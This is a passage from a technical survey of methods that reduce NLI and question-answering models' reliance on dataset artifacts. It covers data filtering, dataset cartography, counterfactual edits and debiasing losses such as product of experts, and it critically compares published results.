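Ambiguous examples almost closed the gap with SQuAD, using fewer examples than random selection. But when the distractor moved, the model kept only about half of the gain from random examples and slightly more than half of the gain from ambiguous ones, so it had partly learned where the distractor was. Every inoculated model did worse on TriviaQA than the original model, though Chen and Tanrikulu describe the loss on other datasets as minimal. They also seem to have drawn the added examples from the 1,787 they used for testing. If so, up to 39% of the test examples had been in the training data, so the scores on Adversarial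 SQuAD and on the shuffled passages are too high.

Inoculating a model against one challenge set can make it worse on another. *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets* (2023) checks for this by testing each inoculated model on every other set. It also trains single models on several challenge sets, one after another or mixed together, because keeping a separate model for each weakness becomes impractical as the number of weaknesses grows.

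## Filtering, balancing and rewriting the training data

Inoculation adds examples of a known weakness to the training data. Dataset makers can also delete some of the existing examples, balance the labels that go with each phrase, or rewrite sentences so that their labels change. These remedies change only the data, so developers can fine-tune any model on it in the usual way.

### Deleting predictable examples

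The simplest filter deletes examples in which a known clue points to the correct label. Gururangan and colleagues warn that this can replace one artifact with another. Suppose "no" appears in 1,000 hypotheses, of which 900 are contradictions, 50 are entailments and 50 are neutral. Deleting the 900 contradictions leaves "no" only in entailed and neutral hypotheses, so a model can learn that the word rules out contradiction. Deletion can also remove useful examples. A hypothesis that says "animal" where the premise says "dog" is easy to label, but it teaches a model that dogs are animals.

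Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, study a method called AFLite, which chooses what to delete without a list of clues. On SNLI it works as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on a random 10% of the data, set that part aside, and use the model to turn every other example into a vector.
2. Split the remaining examples at random many times. Each time, train a linear classifier on the vectors in one part and have it label the other part.
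3. Give each example a predictability score, the share of its predicted labels that were correct.
4. Delete a fixed number of examples with the highest scores, provided that the scores are above a threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 until few examples pass the threshold or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

Each round uses new classifiers, so they can detect clues created by earlier deletions. Repetition also makes the filter stronger. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on data that a single model had filtered in one pass, and 62.6% on an equally large set filtered with the full procedure.

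To test whether filtering helps on other data, Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on all of SNLI, on the 182,000 examples that AFLite kept, and on a random sample of the same size. The table shows the average accuracy of each version over five runs on the HANS pairs where the heuristics give the wrong answer.

| Training data | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI (550,000) | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
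| Random sample (182,000) | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Filtered by AFLite (182,000) | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

Training on the filtered data gave higher accuracy than training on the full set, with a third of the examples. But this comparison covers only pairs whose answer is non-entailment, so part of the gain may come from the model predicting entailment less often, as happened when Min and colleagues added swapped sentences. On a separate set of diagnostic pairs, the filtered data helped slightly with logic, but accuracy on questions of who did what to whom fell from 72.6% to 69.9%.

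Le Bras and colleagues also propose filtered datasets as harder benchmarks. After a stricter filter that kept 92,000 training examples, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% on the original development set to 62.6% on the filtered one. On MNLI and QNLI, the drops were 16 to 24 points. These drops overstate how much the artifacts contributed, because AFLite selected the examples using RoBERTa's own vectors. When it used vectors from the older ESIM model, RoBERTa scored 78.9%.

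Human accuracy fell too, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues suggest that the filter removes some examples that are easy for good reasons. It probably also keeps mislabelled examples, since a classifier rarely predicts the wrong label an example was given. The filter did not remove every clue, as a hypothesis-only RoBERTa still reached 48.5%, down from 72.0%.

### Keeping the examples on which a model wavers

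Dataset cartography is a way to tell useful difficulty from bad labels. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, fine-tune a model on the whole dataset and record, after each of $E$ epochs, the probability that it gives to an example's correct label. The mean of these probabilities is the example's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability:

$$\hat{\mu}_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \hat{\sigma}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big(p_e(y_i \mid x_i) - \hat{\mu}_i\big)^2}$$

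Three invented examples show the regions that result.

| Probability of the correct label after each epoch | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 1.00, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.03 | easy to learn |
| 0.20, 0.70, 0.40, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.26 | ambiguous |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | hard to learn |

"Ambiguous" describes the model's behaviour on an example, which may be clear to a person. Most examples in SNLI are easy to learn. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa from scratch on only the most ambiguous third of each dataset and compared it with RoBERTa trained on the full dataset or on a random third.

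| Trained on | Tested on | All data | Random third | Ambiguous third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.2% |
| SNLI | diagnostic pairs | 61.8% | 60.4% | 63.5% |
| MNLI | MNLI matched | 90.2% | 89.8% | 90.1% |
| MNLI | diagnostic pairs | 65.0% | 64.6% | 66.9% |
| QNLI | QNLI | 93.7% | 92.7% | 93.8% |
| QNLI | Adversarial SQuAD | 81.7% | 78.3% | 83.9% |

The gains over training on the full data are about two points on the out-of-distribution tests, with almost no loss on the ordinary ones. The SNLI and MNLI figures are the best of three runs, so small differences there are uncertain.

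Gardner and colleagues found a likely reason for the gains. They applied their z-test to the ambiguous part of SNLI, after balancing its labels, and to a random sample of the same size. The ambiguous part had far fewer words with a significant skew, and both mild and extreme skews were less common. They still find it unsatisfying to delete whole examples because of one feature. If nearly every example containing "nobody" is a contradiction, a filter that removes the skew may remove almost all of them.

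A model can also fail to learn when all its training examples are ambiguous. On WinoGrande, a dataset of pronoun-like puzzles, RoBERTa did no better than chance when trained on the most ambiguous 17% of the data or less, but it failed with random samples only when they shrank to 1%. Replacing a tenth of the 17% with easy examples let RoBERTa learn, but its accuracy on a related out-of-distribution test was no better than with randomly chosen data.

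The hard-to-learn region contains many labelling errors. Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of WinoGrande's labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the flipped examples from the model's confidence in their labels. The same approach flagged about 15,000 of 500,000 examples in SNLI. Two of the researchers relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged examples without seeing the original labels, and judged 76% of the flagged ones to be mislabelled or unclear, against 4% of the others. A filter that keeps the examples a model gets wrong would also keep these errors.

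### Balancing phrases against labels

A more targeted remedy is to delete examples that contain giveaway phrases. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) search the hypotheses for patterns of up to three words, with gaps allowed, that occur in at least 50 training examples and appear with one label at a rate above a chosen threshold. In MNLI, for instance, 92% of the occurrences of "There are no" are in contradictions. The researchers delete every training example that contains such a pattern, then remove examples from the more common labels until every label has as many as the rarest.

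They tested this on examples they call easy, where every pattern in the hypothesis points to the correct label, and on examples they call hard, where every pattern points to a wrong label. For comparison, they also trained on random samples with the same size and label balance. The table shows ESIM's accuracy on SNLI.

| Threshold | Data kept | All, random | All, filtered | Easy, random | Easy, filtered | Hard, random | Hard, filtered |
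|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0% | 76.8% | 65.3% | 94.6% | 62.5% | 48.9% | 53.8% |
| 70% | 43.8% | 85.9% | 83.8% | 97.2% | 88.2% | 64.2% | 68.8% |
| 80% | 67.4% | 86.9% | 86.2% | 97.3% | 92.1% | 67.9% | 70.9% |
| No deletion | 100% | 87.6% | – | 97.6% | – | 68.2% | – |

Filtering at the strictest threshold cut the accuracy gap between easy and hard examples from about 46 points to 9. Most of that came from a 32-point drop on the easy ones, so a smaller gap is poor evidence of better inference. At the 80% threshold, ESIM scored 2.7 points higher on hard examples than when trained on the full set. The hard set apparently has only 327 examples, so this gain is about nine correct answers. On MNLI, whose patterns are weaker clues, the best gain on hard examples over training on the full data was 0.8 points, and overall accuracy fell by 3.5 points.

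Liu and colleagues respond to the warning about "no" by saying that they delete phrases such as "There are no" but leave other uses of the word in place. This reduces the problem unless the threshold is so low that single words also qualify for deletion.

Deletion is less costly when new examples are cheap. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) describes a method that starts from generated pairs and filters them twice. The first filter keeps a pair only if a model $M$, trained on the original dataset, gives its label a probability above a threshold $\tau$:

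$$\hat{\mathcal{D}}_G = \{(P, H, l) \in \mathcal{D}_G \mid p_M(l \mid P, H) > \tau\}$$

The pairs that fail the first filter are mostly ungrammatical or wrongly labelled. The second filter rejects pairs that add to correlations with a high z-statistic. This order makes sense because $M$ has learned the original artifacts, so the first filter may reject a correct entailment that contains "nobody" and strengthen a skew that the second must remove.

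### Editing an example until its label changes

Rewriting keeps the example and adds a near copy with a different label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowd workers edit a premise or hypothesis as little as possible to give the pair a chosen new label. This turned about 1,700 SNLI pairs into 8,300, including the originals. The table gives a model's accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs and on edited ones.

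| Training data | Ordinary pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original pairs | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| The same pairs with their edits (8,300) | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

Training on the 8,300 augmented pairs gave better results on edited premises than training on 500,000 ordinary ones. When a premise changes and its hypothesis stays, the same hypothesis appears with different labels, so the hypothesis alone doesn't determine the label. A hypothesis-only network scored 69% on SNLI but 44% after Kaushik and colleagues retrained it on the combined set. However, the same kind of workers wrote the training and test edits, so the gain on edited premises could partly reflect their editing habits.

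Gardner and colleagues worked out when edits should remove a skew. In their model, an editor takes an example from a biased dataset, changes some of its words and records the correct new label. The edit sensitivity of a word is the probability that the label changed, among the edited examples that contain the word:

$$s_i = p(y' = \neg y \mid x_i')$$

Let $e_i$ be the probability that an edit adds the word where it was missing or removes it where it was present. If these quantities are independent of each other and of the words in the text, the edited examples are free of the skew only if the original data had none, $e_i = 1$, or $s_i = 1/2$. Setting $e_i = 1$ would mean adding every missing word to every example, so in practice edits should aim for $s_i = 1/2$, changing the label about half the time for each feature that they change.

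A simple case shows why. Suppose 80% of the reviews that contain "amazing" are positive, and the editors always leave the word in place. After editing, the positive share is

$$0.8(1 - s) + 0.2s = 0.8 - 0.6s$$

With $s = 0.5$ the share is 50%. If every edit changes the label, the share falls to 20%, and the clue predicts the opposite label. Keeping the originals alongside the edits would restore an even split, but only if the editors leave the word in place.

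Gardner and colleagues checked two datasets that researchers had edited by hand. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about paragraphs, the median edit sensitivity (the share of edits that changed the label) was 0.429. Many words in the original questions were skewed towards one answer, but almost none in the edited questions were. In the IMDb film reviews every edit changed the label, so the median was 1.00, and the words were as skewed as before. This is probably because someone who turns a negative review into a positive one replaces "awful" with "amazing", so the words change along with the label.

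That kind of editing violates the independence assumptions, which Gardner and colleagues call very strong and unrealistic for human edits. Editing that violates them can add bias to an unbiased dataset. Gardner and colleagues offer the one-half rule as a guideline for monitoring edits while people write them. Two datasets fit the rule, but this is modest support because questions and film reviews differ in many other ways.

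### Why the edits may not improve generalization

Kaushik and colleagues' comparison with 8,300 original pairs already suggests that edits help less than new examples on ordinary data. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested models trained on the same edited set on other data. They trained RoBERTa on the 1,700 originals, on the 8,300 pairs with edits and on five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, with 20 runs for each round of training.

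On MNLI, training with the edits gave better results than training on the 1,700 originals alone, but the median score was no better than with the same number of ordinary pairs. On the test that appends "and false is not true", the model trained with edits did worse than the other two models. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. They left out HANS because all their models scored below 3% on it.

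They attribute the limited benefit to repetition. Each edit copies most of its original, so the edited set contains 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an ordinary sample of the same size. They also report that an earlier study of BoolQ found edited data no better than new data unless editing was cheaper. If an edit takes a worker about as long as a new example, there is little reason to pay for edits as training data. They still recommend using edits for testing.

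*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) gives a theoretical reason why training on edited examples can fail to help. It separates robust features, which determine the label, from spurious ones. An ideal edit changes all the relevant robust features and nothing else, but workers who rely on simple patterns may change only a few. If they always turn an entailment into a contradiction by replacing "outside" with "inside", the verb stays the same while the label changes, so the verb looks as uninformative as an artifact. A model trained on these pairs can learn about locations and undervalue verbs, which it will need on other data.

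### Edits written by language models

Language models can make edits more cheaply and with more variety than people can. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) drops the requirement that edits be minimal and generates looser rewrites that resemble the original document. Adding these rewrites to the training data improved sentiment classification both in and out of domain, and in some settings they worked better than edits by people. This fits Huang and colleagues' explanation, though sentiment is a different task from inference.

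*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) combines model-written edits with a list of phrases that can give away the label. It ranks two-word phrases by a version of local mutual information that uses the logarithm of a phrase's frequency. The usual version ranks "in the" first for contradiction in SNLI, although only 42% of its uses are in contradiction examples. The logarithmic version ranks "nobody is" first, and all 1,784 of its uses are in contradiction examples.

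GPT-5 mini edited the premises of SNLI pairs whose hypotheses contain one of the top clue phrases, changing each pair's label but leaving the hypothesis unchanged. Two language models, one of them GPT-5 mini, had to approve each edit. In the originals and edits combined, a phrase such as "nobody is" therefore appears equally often with contradiction and entailment.

Román Jaimes then continued training ELECTRA-Small, which he had already fine-tuned on SNLI. In one version he used only the 14,631 originals and their edits. In the other, he added an equal number of random SNLI pairs, resampled each epoch. Consistency is the share of test pairs for which the model labels both the original and its edit correctly.

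| Further training | SNLI accuracy | Accuracy on originals and edits | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Originals and edits only | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| With new SNLI samples each epoch | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

He attributes the 5.3-point loss on SNLI to forgetting. Label imbalance is another possible explanation, because no edit produces a neutral pair and only a sixth of the combined originals and edits are neutral. Gupta and colleagues' RoBERTa probably lost accuracy for a similar reason after training on edits without neutral examples. The random SNLI pairs raise the neutral share to about a quarter, which may be part of why they help.

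The consistency gain is large, but the same editing model, instructions and judges produced both the training edits and the 468 test edits. The judges also treated anything a premise did not mention as absent, so an ordinary reader might label some of the contradictions they accepted as neutral. Gardner and colleagues suggest using different processes for training and test data to avoid shared quirks. Testing the model on MNLI, as Huang and colleagues did, would help show how much of the gain carries over to sentences GPT-5 mini did not edit.

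## Training against a deliberately biased model

A developer can change how much a model learns from each training example instead of deleting or rewriting examples. The usual way is to train a second model that can use only the shortcut feature, and to use its predictions to adjust the loss of the model the developer intends to keep.

### The recipe

For a known artifact, such as words in the hypothesis that give away the label, the procedure has four steps:

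1. Train a biased model that sees only the shortcut feature. For giveaway words, this is a hypothesis-only model.
2. Freeze the biased model and record the probabilities that it gives to the labels of every training example.
3. Train the main model on the complete examples, with a loss that combines its own probabilities with the recorded ones. Only the main model's weights change.
4. Discard the biased model and use the main model alone on new data.

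*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) and *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) introduced this method at about the same time. The biased model already accounts for the labels that the shortcut feature predicts, so the main model gains little by learning the shortcut too. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) trains both models together instead of freezing the biased one, but keeps the biased model's loss from changing any parts the two share.

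A hypothesis-only model cannot capture word overlap, so Clark and colleagues gave a small classifier five features of each premise-hypothesis pair, such as whether every hypothesis word appears in the premise and what share of them do. They also made the classifier split the probability it did not assign to entailment equally between neutral and contradiction, so it only had to separate entailment from the other two labels.

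A cruder method deletes every example that the biased model labels correctly. When He and colleagues tried this with a biased model built on overlap and negation features, BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 51.7%. On HANS, BERT then predicted non-entailment for nearly every pair, the opposite of its original mistake.

### Five ways to combine the models

For one training example, let $b_j$ be the probability that the biased model gives to label $j$, $p_j$ the main model's probability, and $y$ the correct label. Reweighting multiplies the ordinary loss by the probability that the biased model gives to the wrong labels:

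$$L = -(1 - b_y)\log p_y$$

Debiased focal loss, from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, raises that weight to a power $\gamma$:

$$L = -(1 - b_y)^{\gamma}\log p_y$$

The published formula lacks the minus sign. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary training and $\gamma = 1$ gives reweighting. With the default of $\gamma = 2$, an example that the biased model gets right with 90% confidence keeps 1% of its loss.

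The product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the results to add up to one. The loss then uses the combined probability $q$:

$$q = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \log b), \qquad L = -\log q_y$$

The learned-mixin, from Clark and colleagues, adds a gate $g(x)$ that sets how much the biased model counts for each example:

$$q = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p + g(x)\log b\big), \qquad g(x) = \log\big(1 + e^{w \cdot h}\big)$$

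Here $h$ is the main model's last hidden vector for the example and $w$ is a vector of weights learned in training. A gate of 1 gives the product of experts and a gate of 0 gives ordinary training. The main model can therefore learn the shortcut itself and close the gate. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues add an entropy penalty with strength $\lambda$:

$$R = \lambda\, H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(g(x)\log b)\big), \qquad H(z) = -\sum_j z_j \log z_j$$

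Entropy is highest when all labels are equally likely, as they are when the gate is closed, so the penalty pushes the gate open.

Confidence regularization, which Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) propose in *Mind the Trade-off*, changes the target and leaves the weight of each example alone. They first train an ordinary copy of the model, the teacher, and record its probabilities $\hat{p}$. They then flatten these according to how well the biased model did:

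$$S_j = \frac{\hat{p}_j^{\,1-b_y}}{\sum_k \hat{p}_k^{\,1-b_y}}, \qquad L = -\sum_j S_j \log p_j$$

Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 0.96 to the correct label and 0.02 to each of the other two. If the biased model assigns 0.90 to the correct label, the main model's target for that label is only 0.42. If the biased model assigns it 0.05, the target is 0.95. The correct label is still the most likely in both cases, so the main model learns the answer, but with less confidence on examples where the shortcut is enough.

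### Why the product works

Let $z_j$ be the main model's score for label $j$ before softmax. Since $\log p_j$ differs from $z_j$ by the same constant for every label, the combined probability is $q = \mathrm{softmax}(z + \log b)$, and the loss is

$$L = -z_y - \log b_y + \log \sum_k b_k e^{z_k}$$

Its gradient with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = \frac{b_j e^{z_j}}{\sum_k b_k e^{z_k}} - \mathbb{1}[j = y] = q_j - \mathbb{1}[j = y]$$

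The gradient on the correct label's score therefore has size $1 - q_y$, compared with $1 - p_y$ in ordinary training. Suppose the main model starts by giving each label a probability of one third, and the biased model gives the labels 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The table shows how strongly one example pushes up the score of its correct label.

| Training | First label correct (biased model right) | Second label correct (biased model wrong) |
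|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Reweighting | 0.067 | 0.633 |
| Debiased focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | 0.007 | 0.602 |
| Product of experts | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Reweighting and focal loss can only reduce an example's influence, while the product of experts also increases it when the biased model is wrong. The product also corrects the shortcut's answer more than the other wrong label. When the second label is correct, it lowers the score of the first label, which the shortcut favors, by 0.90 and the third's by only 0.05, whereas reweighting lowers both by about 0.32. He and colleagues point out that the main model learns nothing from an example if the biased model is certain and right, because the gradient is zero, and that training is ordinary if the biased model gives every label the same probability.

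Clark and colleagues also give a probabilistic justification. Let $x^b$ be the shortcut feature and $x^{-b}$ everything else in the example. If the two are independent given the label $c$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(c \mid x^{-b})\,\frac{p(c \mid x^{b})}{p(c)}$$

The biased model estimates $p(c \mid x^b)$, and $p(c)$ is constant when the labels are equally common, so it can be ignored. Training the product of the two models' predictions to match the label then encourages the main model to estimate $p(c \mid x^{-b})$, the prediction without the shortcut feature.

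This works only if the biased model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a feature points to the right label in 90% of its training examples, the other 10% are split evenly between the other two labels, and the main model has no other information about these examples. Training converges when the two models' combined probabilities match these shares, so the probability the main model gives the label the feature points to depends on the probability the biased model gives it.

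| Biased model's probability for that label | Main model's probability for it |
|---|---|
| 0.70 (too cautious) | 0.66 |
| 0.90 (accurate) | 0.33 |
| 0.99 (too confident) | 0.04 |

When the biased model is underconfident, the main model still learns most of the shortcut. When the biased model is overconfident, the main model learns to avoid the shortcut's answer. In *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove that inaccurate probabilities from the biased model can harm debiasing, and find that the usual biased models produce them. Correcting these probabilities before training the main model consistently improved out-of-distribution accuracy on natural language inference and fact verification.

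### Planted cues that break each method

Clark and colleagues added a token to the start of MNLI hypotheses and tested a model similar to ESIM on pairs where the token was random. In one version, the token matched the correct label in 80% of training pairs. In another, it matched in only 3%, so it usually ruled out one label. In a third, a second token at the end of the hypothesis indicated whether the first was reliable, but the biased model received only the first.

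| Training | Token names the label | Token rules out a label | Reliability varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Reweighting | 75.4% | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| Product of experts | 76.3% | 77.3% | 71.9% |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Ordinary, with a random token in training | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

Reweighting did little when the token ruled out a label, because the biased model then gave the correct label a probability of about 0.5 on almost every example, which made the weights nearly equal. The product of experts did poorly when the token's reliability varied. The main model could detect when the biased model was probably wrong, so it learned to cancel the biased model's guess and gave the label named by an unreliable token 22.5% instead of a third. The learned-mixin avoided this by closing its gate on those examples.

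### Results and their cost

The next table gives accuracy on all of HANS, where the heuristics alone score 50%. The two halves count equally, so a model can't raise this score just by rejecting more hypotheses. All results are for BERT trained on MNLI. The spreads are standard deviations over four runs for Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues and five for Utama and colleagues. Clark and colleagues report no spreads but mention high variance between runs.

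| Method | Study | HANS, ordinary | HANS, debiased | Change on MNLI, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Clark and colleagues | 62.4% | 69.2% | −0.7 |
| Debiased focal loss | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 61.9 ± 1.9% | 69.3 ± 0.2% | −0.6 |
| Product of experts | Clark and colleagues | 62.4% | 67.9% | −1.3 |
| Product of experts | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 61.9 ± 1.9% | 66.3 ± 0.6% | −0.3 |
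| Product of experts | Utama and colleagues | 61.1 ± 1.1% | 69.2 ± 2.6% | −1.6 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | Clark and colleagues | 62.4% | 66.2% | −0.3 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | Utama and colleagues | 61.1 ± 1.1% | 64.9 ± 2.4% | slight loss |
| Confidence regularization | Utama and colleagues | 61.1 ± 1.1% | 69.1 ± 1.2% | +0.1 |

Every method improves on ordinary training, by 4 to 8 points, but the results vary too widely to rank most of them. Three studies of the same product of experts differ by up to three points, as much as most of the methods differ from each other. The clearest difference is that confidence regularization matched the product of experts on HANS without losing accuracy on MNLI. Part of its gain does not come from the biased model, since training on the teacher's unmodified probabilities alone raised the HANS score to 64.4%.

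Utama and colleagues also used biased models given only the hypothesis or, for FEVER, only the claim. The scores on MNLI-hard, the hard part of the MNLI test set, come from one run.

| Training | MNLI | MNLI-hard | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3 ± 0.3% | 76.8% | 85.8 ± 0.1% | 57.9 ± 1.1% |
| Product of experts | 83.5 ± 0.4% | 79.8% | 83.3 ± 0.3% | 61.7 ± 1.5% |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 80.5 ± 0.4% | 79.2% | 83.1 ± 0.7% | 60.4 ± 2.4% |
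| Confidence regularization | 84.6 ± 0.2% | 78.3% | 86.4 ± 0.2% | 60.5 ± 0.4% |

Here the product gains most on the hard data but loses accuracy on the ordinary data. FEVER-Symmetric has only two labels, so guessing would score about 50%, and all the debiased models are still closer to that than to their scores on the ordinary data. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did much better with the product, scoring 66.3% compared with 56.5% for ordinary training, with no loss on FEVER. They used a different biased model and trained it together with the main model, and either difference might explain the larger gain. On a second version of FEVER-Symmetric, the learned-mixin gained half a point, well within the spread.

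The main model loses accuracy on MNLI because it gets little training on the examples that the biased model solves. Utama and colleagues found that a model trained with a product of experts lost accuracy mainly on these examples. Adding the biased model back at test time restored the accuracy on MNLI, but also brought back the original failure on HANS.

Weaker main models lose more accuracy on the whole test set. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues applied focal loss to InferSent, an older sentence encoder. Its accuracy on SNLI's hard examples rose from 68.9% to 73.1%, but its accuracy on the whole test set fell from 84.2% to 73.5%. With BERT, the same loss raised accuracy on the hard examples by 2.5 points and lowered accuracy on the whole test set by one point.

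When a shortcut solves most of the dataset, all the methods have few examples left to learn from. In QQP, a dataset of paired Quora questions, word overlap alone is enough to label almost 80% of the training pairs correctly. The biased model is over 80% confident in the correct label on 53% of the pairs, compared with 12% in MNLI. On the Quora part of PAWS, Utama and colleagues' ordinary BERT classified 97% of the duplicates and 10% of the non-duplicates correctly. With product of experts it got 71% and 50%, and with confidence regularization 91% and 20%. Product of experts raised the average of the two figures more, but the model then missed over a quarter of the true duplicates.

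### How strong to make the biased model

If the biased model captures too little of the artifact, the main model can still learn the shortcut, but if it captures too much, the main model loses useful examples. He et al. compared three biased models for BERT on MNLI. The last column gives F1 for non-entailment on HANS's overlap, subsequence and constituent pairs.

| Biased model | Its own accuracy on MNLI | BERT on MNLI | BERT on HANS (F1) |
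|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.5% | 7.8 / 0.4 / 11.9 |
| Hypothesis only | 52.5% | 84.3% | 79.8 / 23.7 / 40.8 |
| Bag of words from both sentences | 66.1% | 82.1% | 75.2 / 29.5 / 40.3 |
| Overlap and negation features | 65.4% | 81.7% | 70.9 / 41.2 / 61.0 |

The biased model with overlap features helped most on subsequences and constituents, as expected from its design, but it also lowered MNLI accuracy the most. The large gain from the hypothesis-only model is suspicious because that model has no information about overlap. Karimi Mahabadi et al. found no gain on HANS from a hypothesis-only biased model, which gave 60.4% against 61.9% for ordinary training. He et al. trained BERT for eight passes with the product and four without it. BERT's HANS score keeps rising with longer training, so part of the gain over the first row probably comes from the extra passes.

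### Choosing settings without seeing the test

Someone who deploys a model doesn't know how its future data will differ from the training data, so choosing settings by their score on the challenge set makes an experiment unfair. Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the entropy penalty this way because none of their datasets had a development set with a related but different shift, and they call this an important caveat. Their values ranged from 0.005 on planted tokens to 2.0 on Adversarial SQuAD, which gives a developer with a new dataset little guidance. When Utama and colleagues reused the value chosen for HANS for hypothesis artifacts, the learned-mixin lost almost four points on MNLI.

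With $\gamma$ fixed at 2, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' focal loss reached 69.3% on HANS. Choosing the best of five values on HANS itself, $\gamma = 3$, raised the score to 72.0% but lowered the MNLI score by another 1.2 points. They also trained models on SNLI and tested them on ten other datasets, not including MNLI. Both of their methods improved results on all ten, by 0.2 to 3.8 points. But they tuned the strength of debiasing on each target dataset's development data, which a developer could not do for unknown data.

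Researchers can also build knowledge of the test into the biased model. On Adversarial SQuAD, Clark and colleagues used a biased model that picks the sentence most similar to the question. They also tried a version that ignores pronouns and numbers, because the test's distractor sentences never share these with the question. The learned-mixin with penalty raised the F1 score from 42.5 to 48.3 with the general version and to 51.8 with the tailored one, but the tailored version also lowered the score on ordinary SQuAD by about five points. Without the penalty, the average gate fell to 0.13 and the score did not improve.

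### Several artifacts at once

A model debiased against one artifact can still use another. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues multiply the main model's probabilities by those of several biased models:

$$q = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\log p + \sum_{m=1}^{K} \log b^{(m)}\Big)$$

When trained against two biased models, one for the hypothesis and one for overlap, BERT scored 78.6% on the hard part of MNLI, up from 77.6%, and 68.0 ± 1.2% on HANS, up from 61.9%. Using both kept most of the gain from each biased model alone and barely changed accuracy on MNLI.

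Adding a third artifact undid this when Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) combined biased models for overlap, the hypothesis and sentence length in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*.

| BERT trained against | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.8% | 83.5% |
| Overlap, with the product | 71.0% | 82.8% |
| Sentence length, with the product | 59.5% | 80.9% |
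| All three, with the product | 61.5% | 81.2% |
| All three, with the reweighting weights multiplied | 54.6% | 84.0% |
| Three reweighted models, one per artifact, used together | 72.5% | 84.5% |

Training against sentence length alone lowered accuracy on HANS, so the length model probably caused much of the harm. Another likely cause is that the biased models use some of the same evidence, since a hypothesis-only model can also use the hypothesis's length. If three models each give a label a probability of 0.8 because of the same clue, their normalized product gives it 0.996, and the main model learns to avoid that label.

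Combining the answers of three separately debiased models worked best, but it triples the computation needed for each prediction. Combining several models often raises accuracy by itself, so three ordinary models would have been a fairer baseline than one. Using the product to debias against overlap also lowered accuracy from 73.9% to 70.1% on MNLI examples whose hypothesis contains misleading phrases.

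### Artifacts that carry real information

The words in two sentences are partial evidence of how the sentences relate, so a bag-of-words model is a poor guide to what the main model should not learn. When He and colleagues used one as the biased model, accuracy on MNLI fell from 72.2% to 56.3% for DAM, which ignores word order. BERT's accuracy fell by only 2.4 points, perhaps because it can learn from more than the words alone.

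Negation is also real evidence, but training on the product of the biased and main models' predictions shrinks the gradient on the contradictions that the hypothesis gives away. The independence assumption also fails, because the effect of "not" on the label depends on the premise. Methods that remove the hypothesis clues from the model's internal vectors can do worse. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues cite an earlier adversarial method that lowered InferSent's accuracy on SNLI's hard examples from 68.9% to 66.3%, while their product raised it to 73.7%. The product acts only on the main model's answers, so the model's vectors may still contain the shortcut feature.

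### Answer positions in question answering

The same losses work for tasks whose answer is a span of text, because choosing the span's first and last words can be treated as classification. *Look at the First Sentence* (2020) reports that 28,263 of the 87,599 training answers in SQuAD are in the first sentence of the passage. It shows that BERT learns to prefer that position when all its training answers are there. Shuffling the sentences of the training passages recovered most of the performance lost to this preference.

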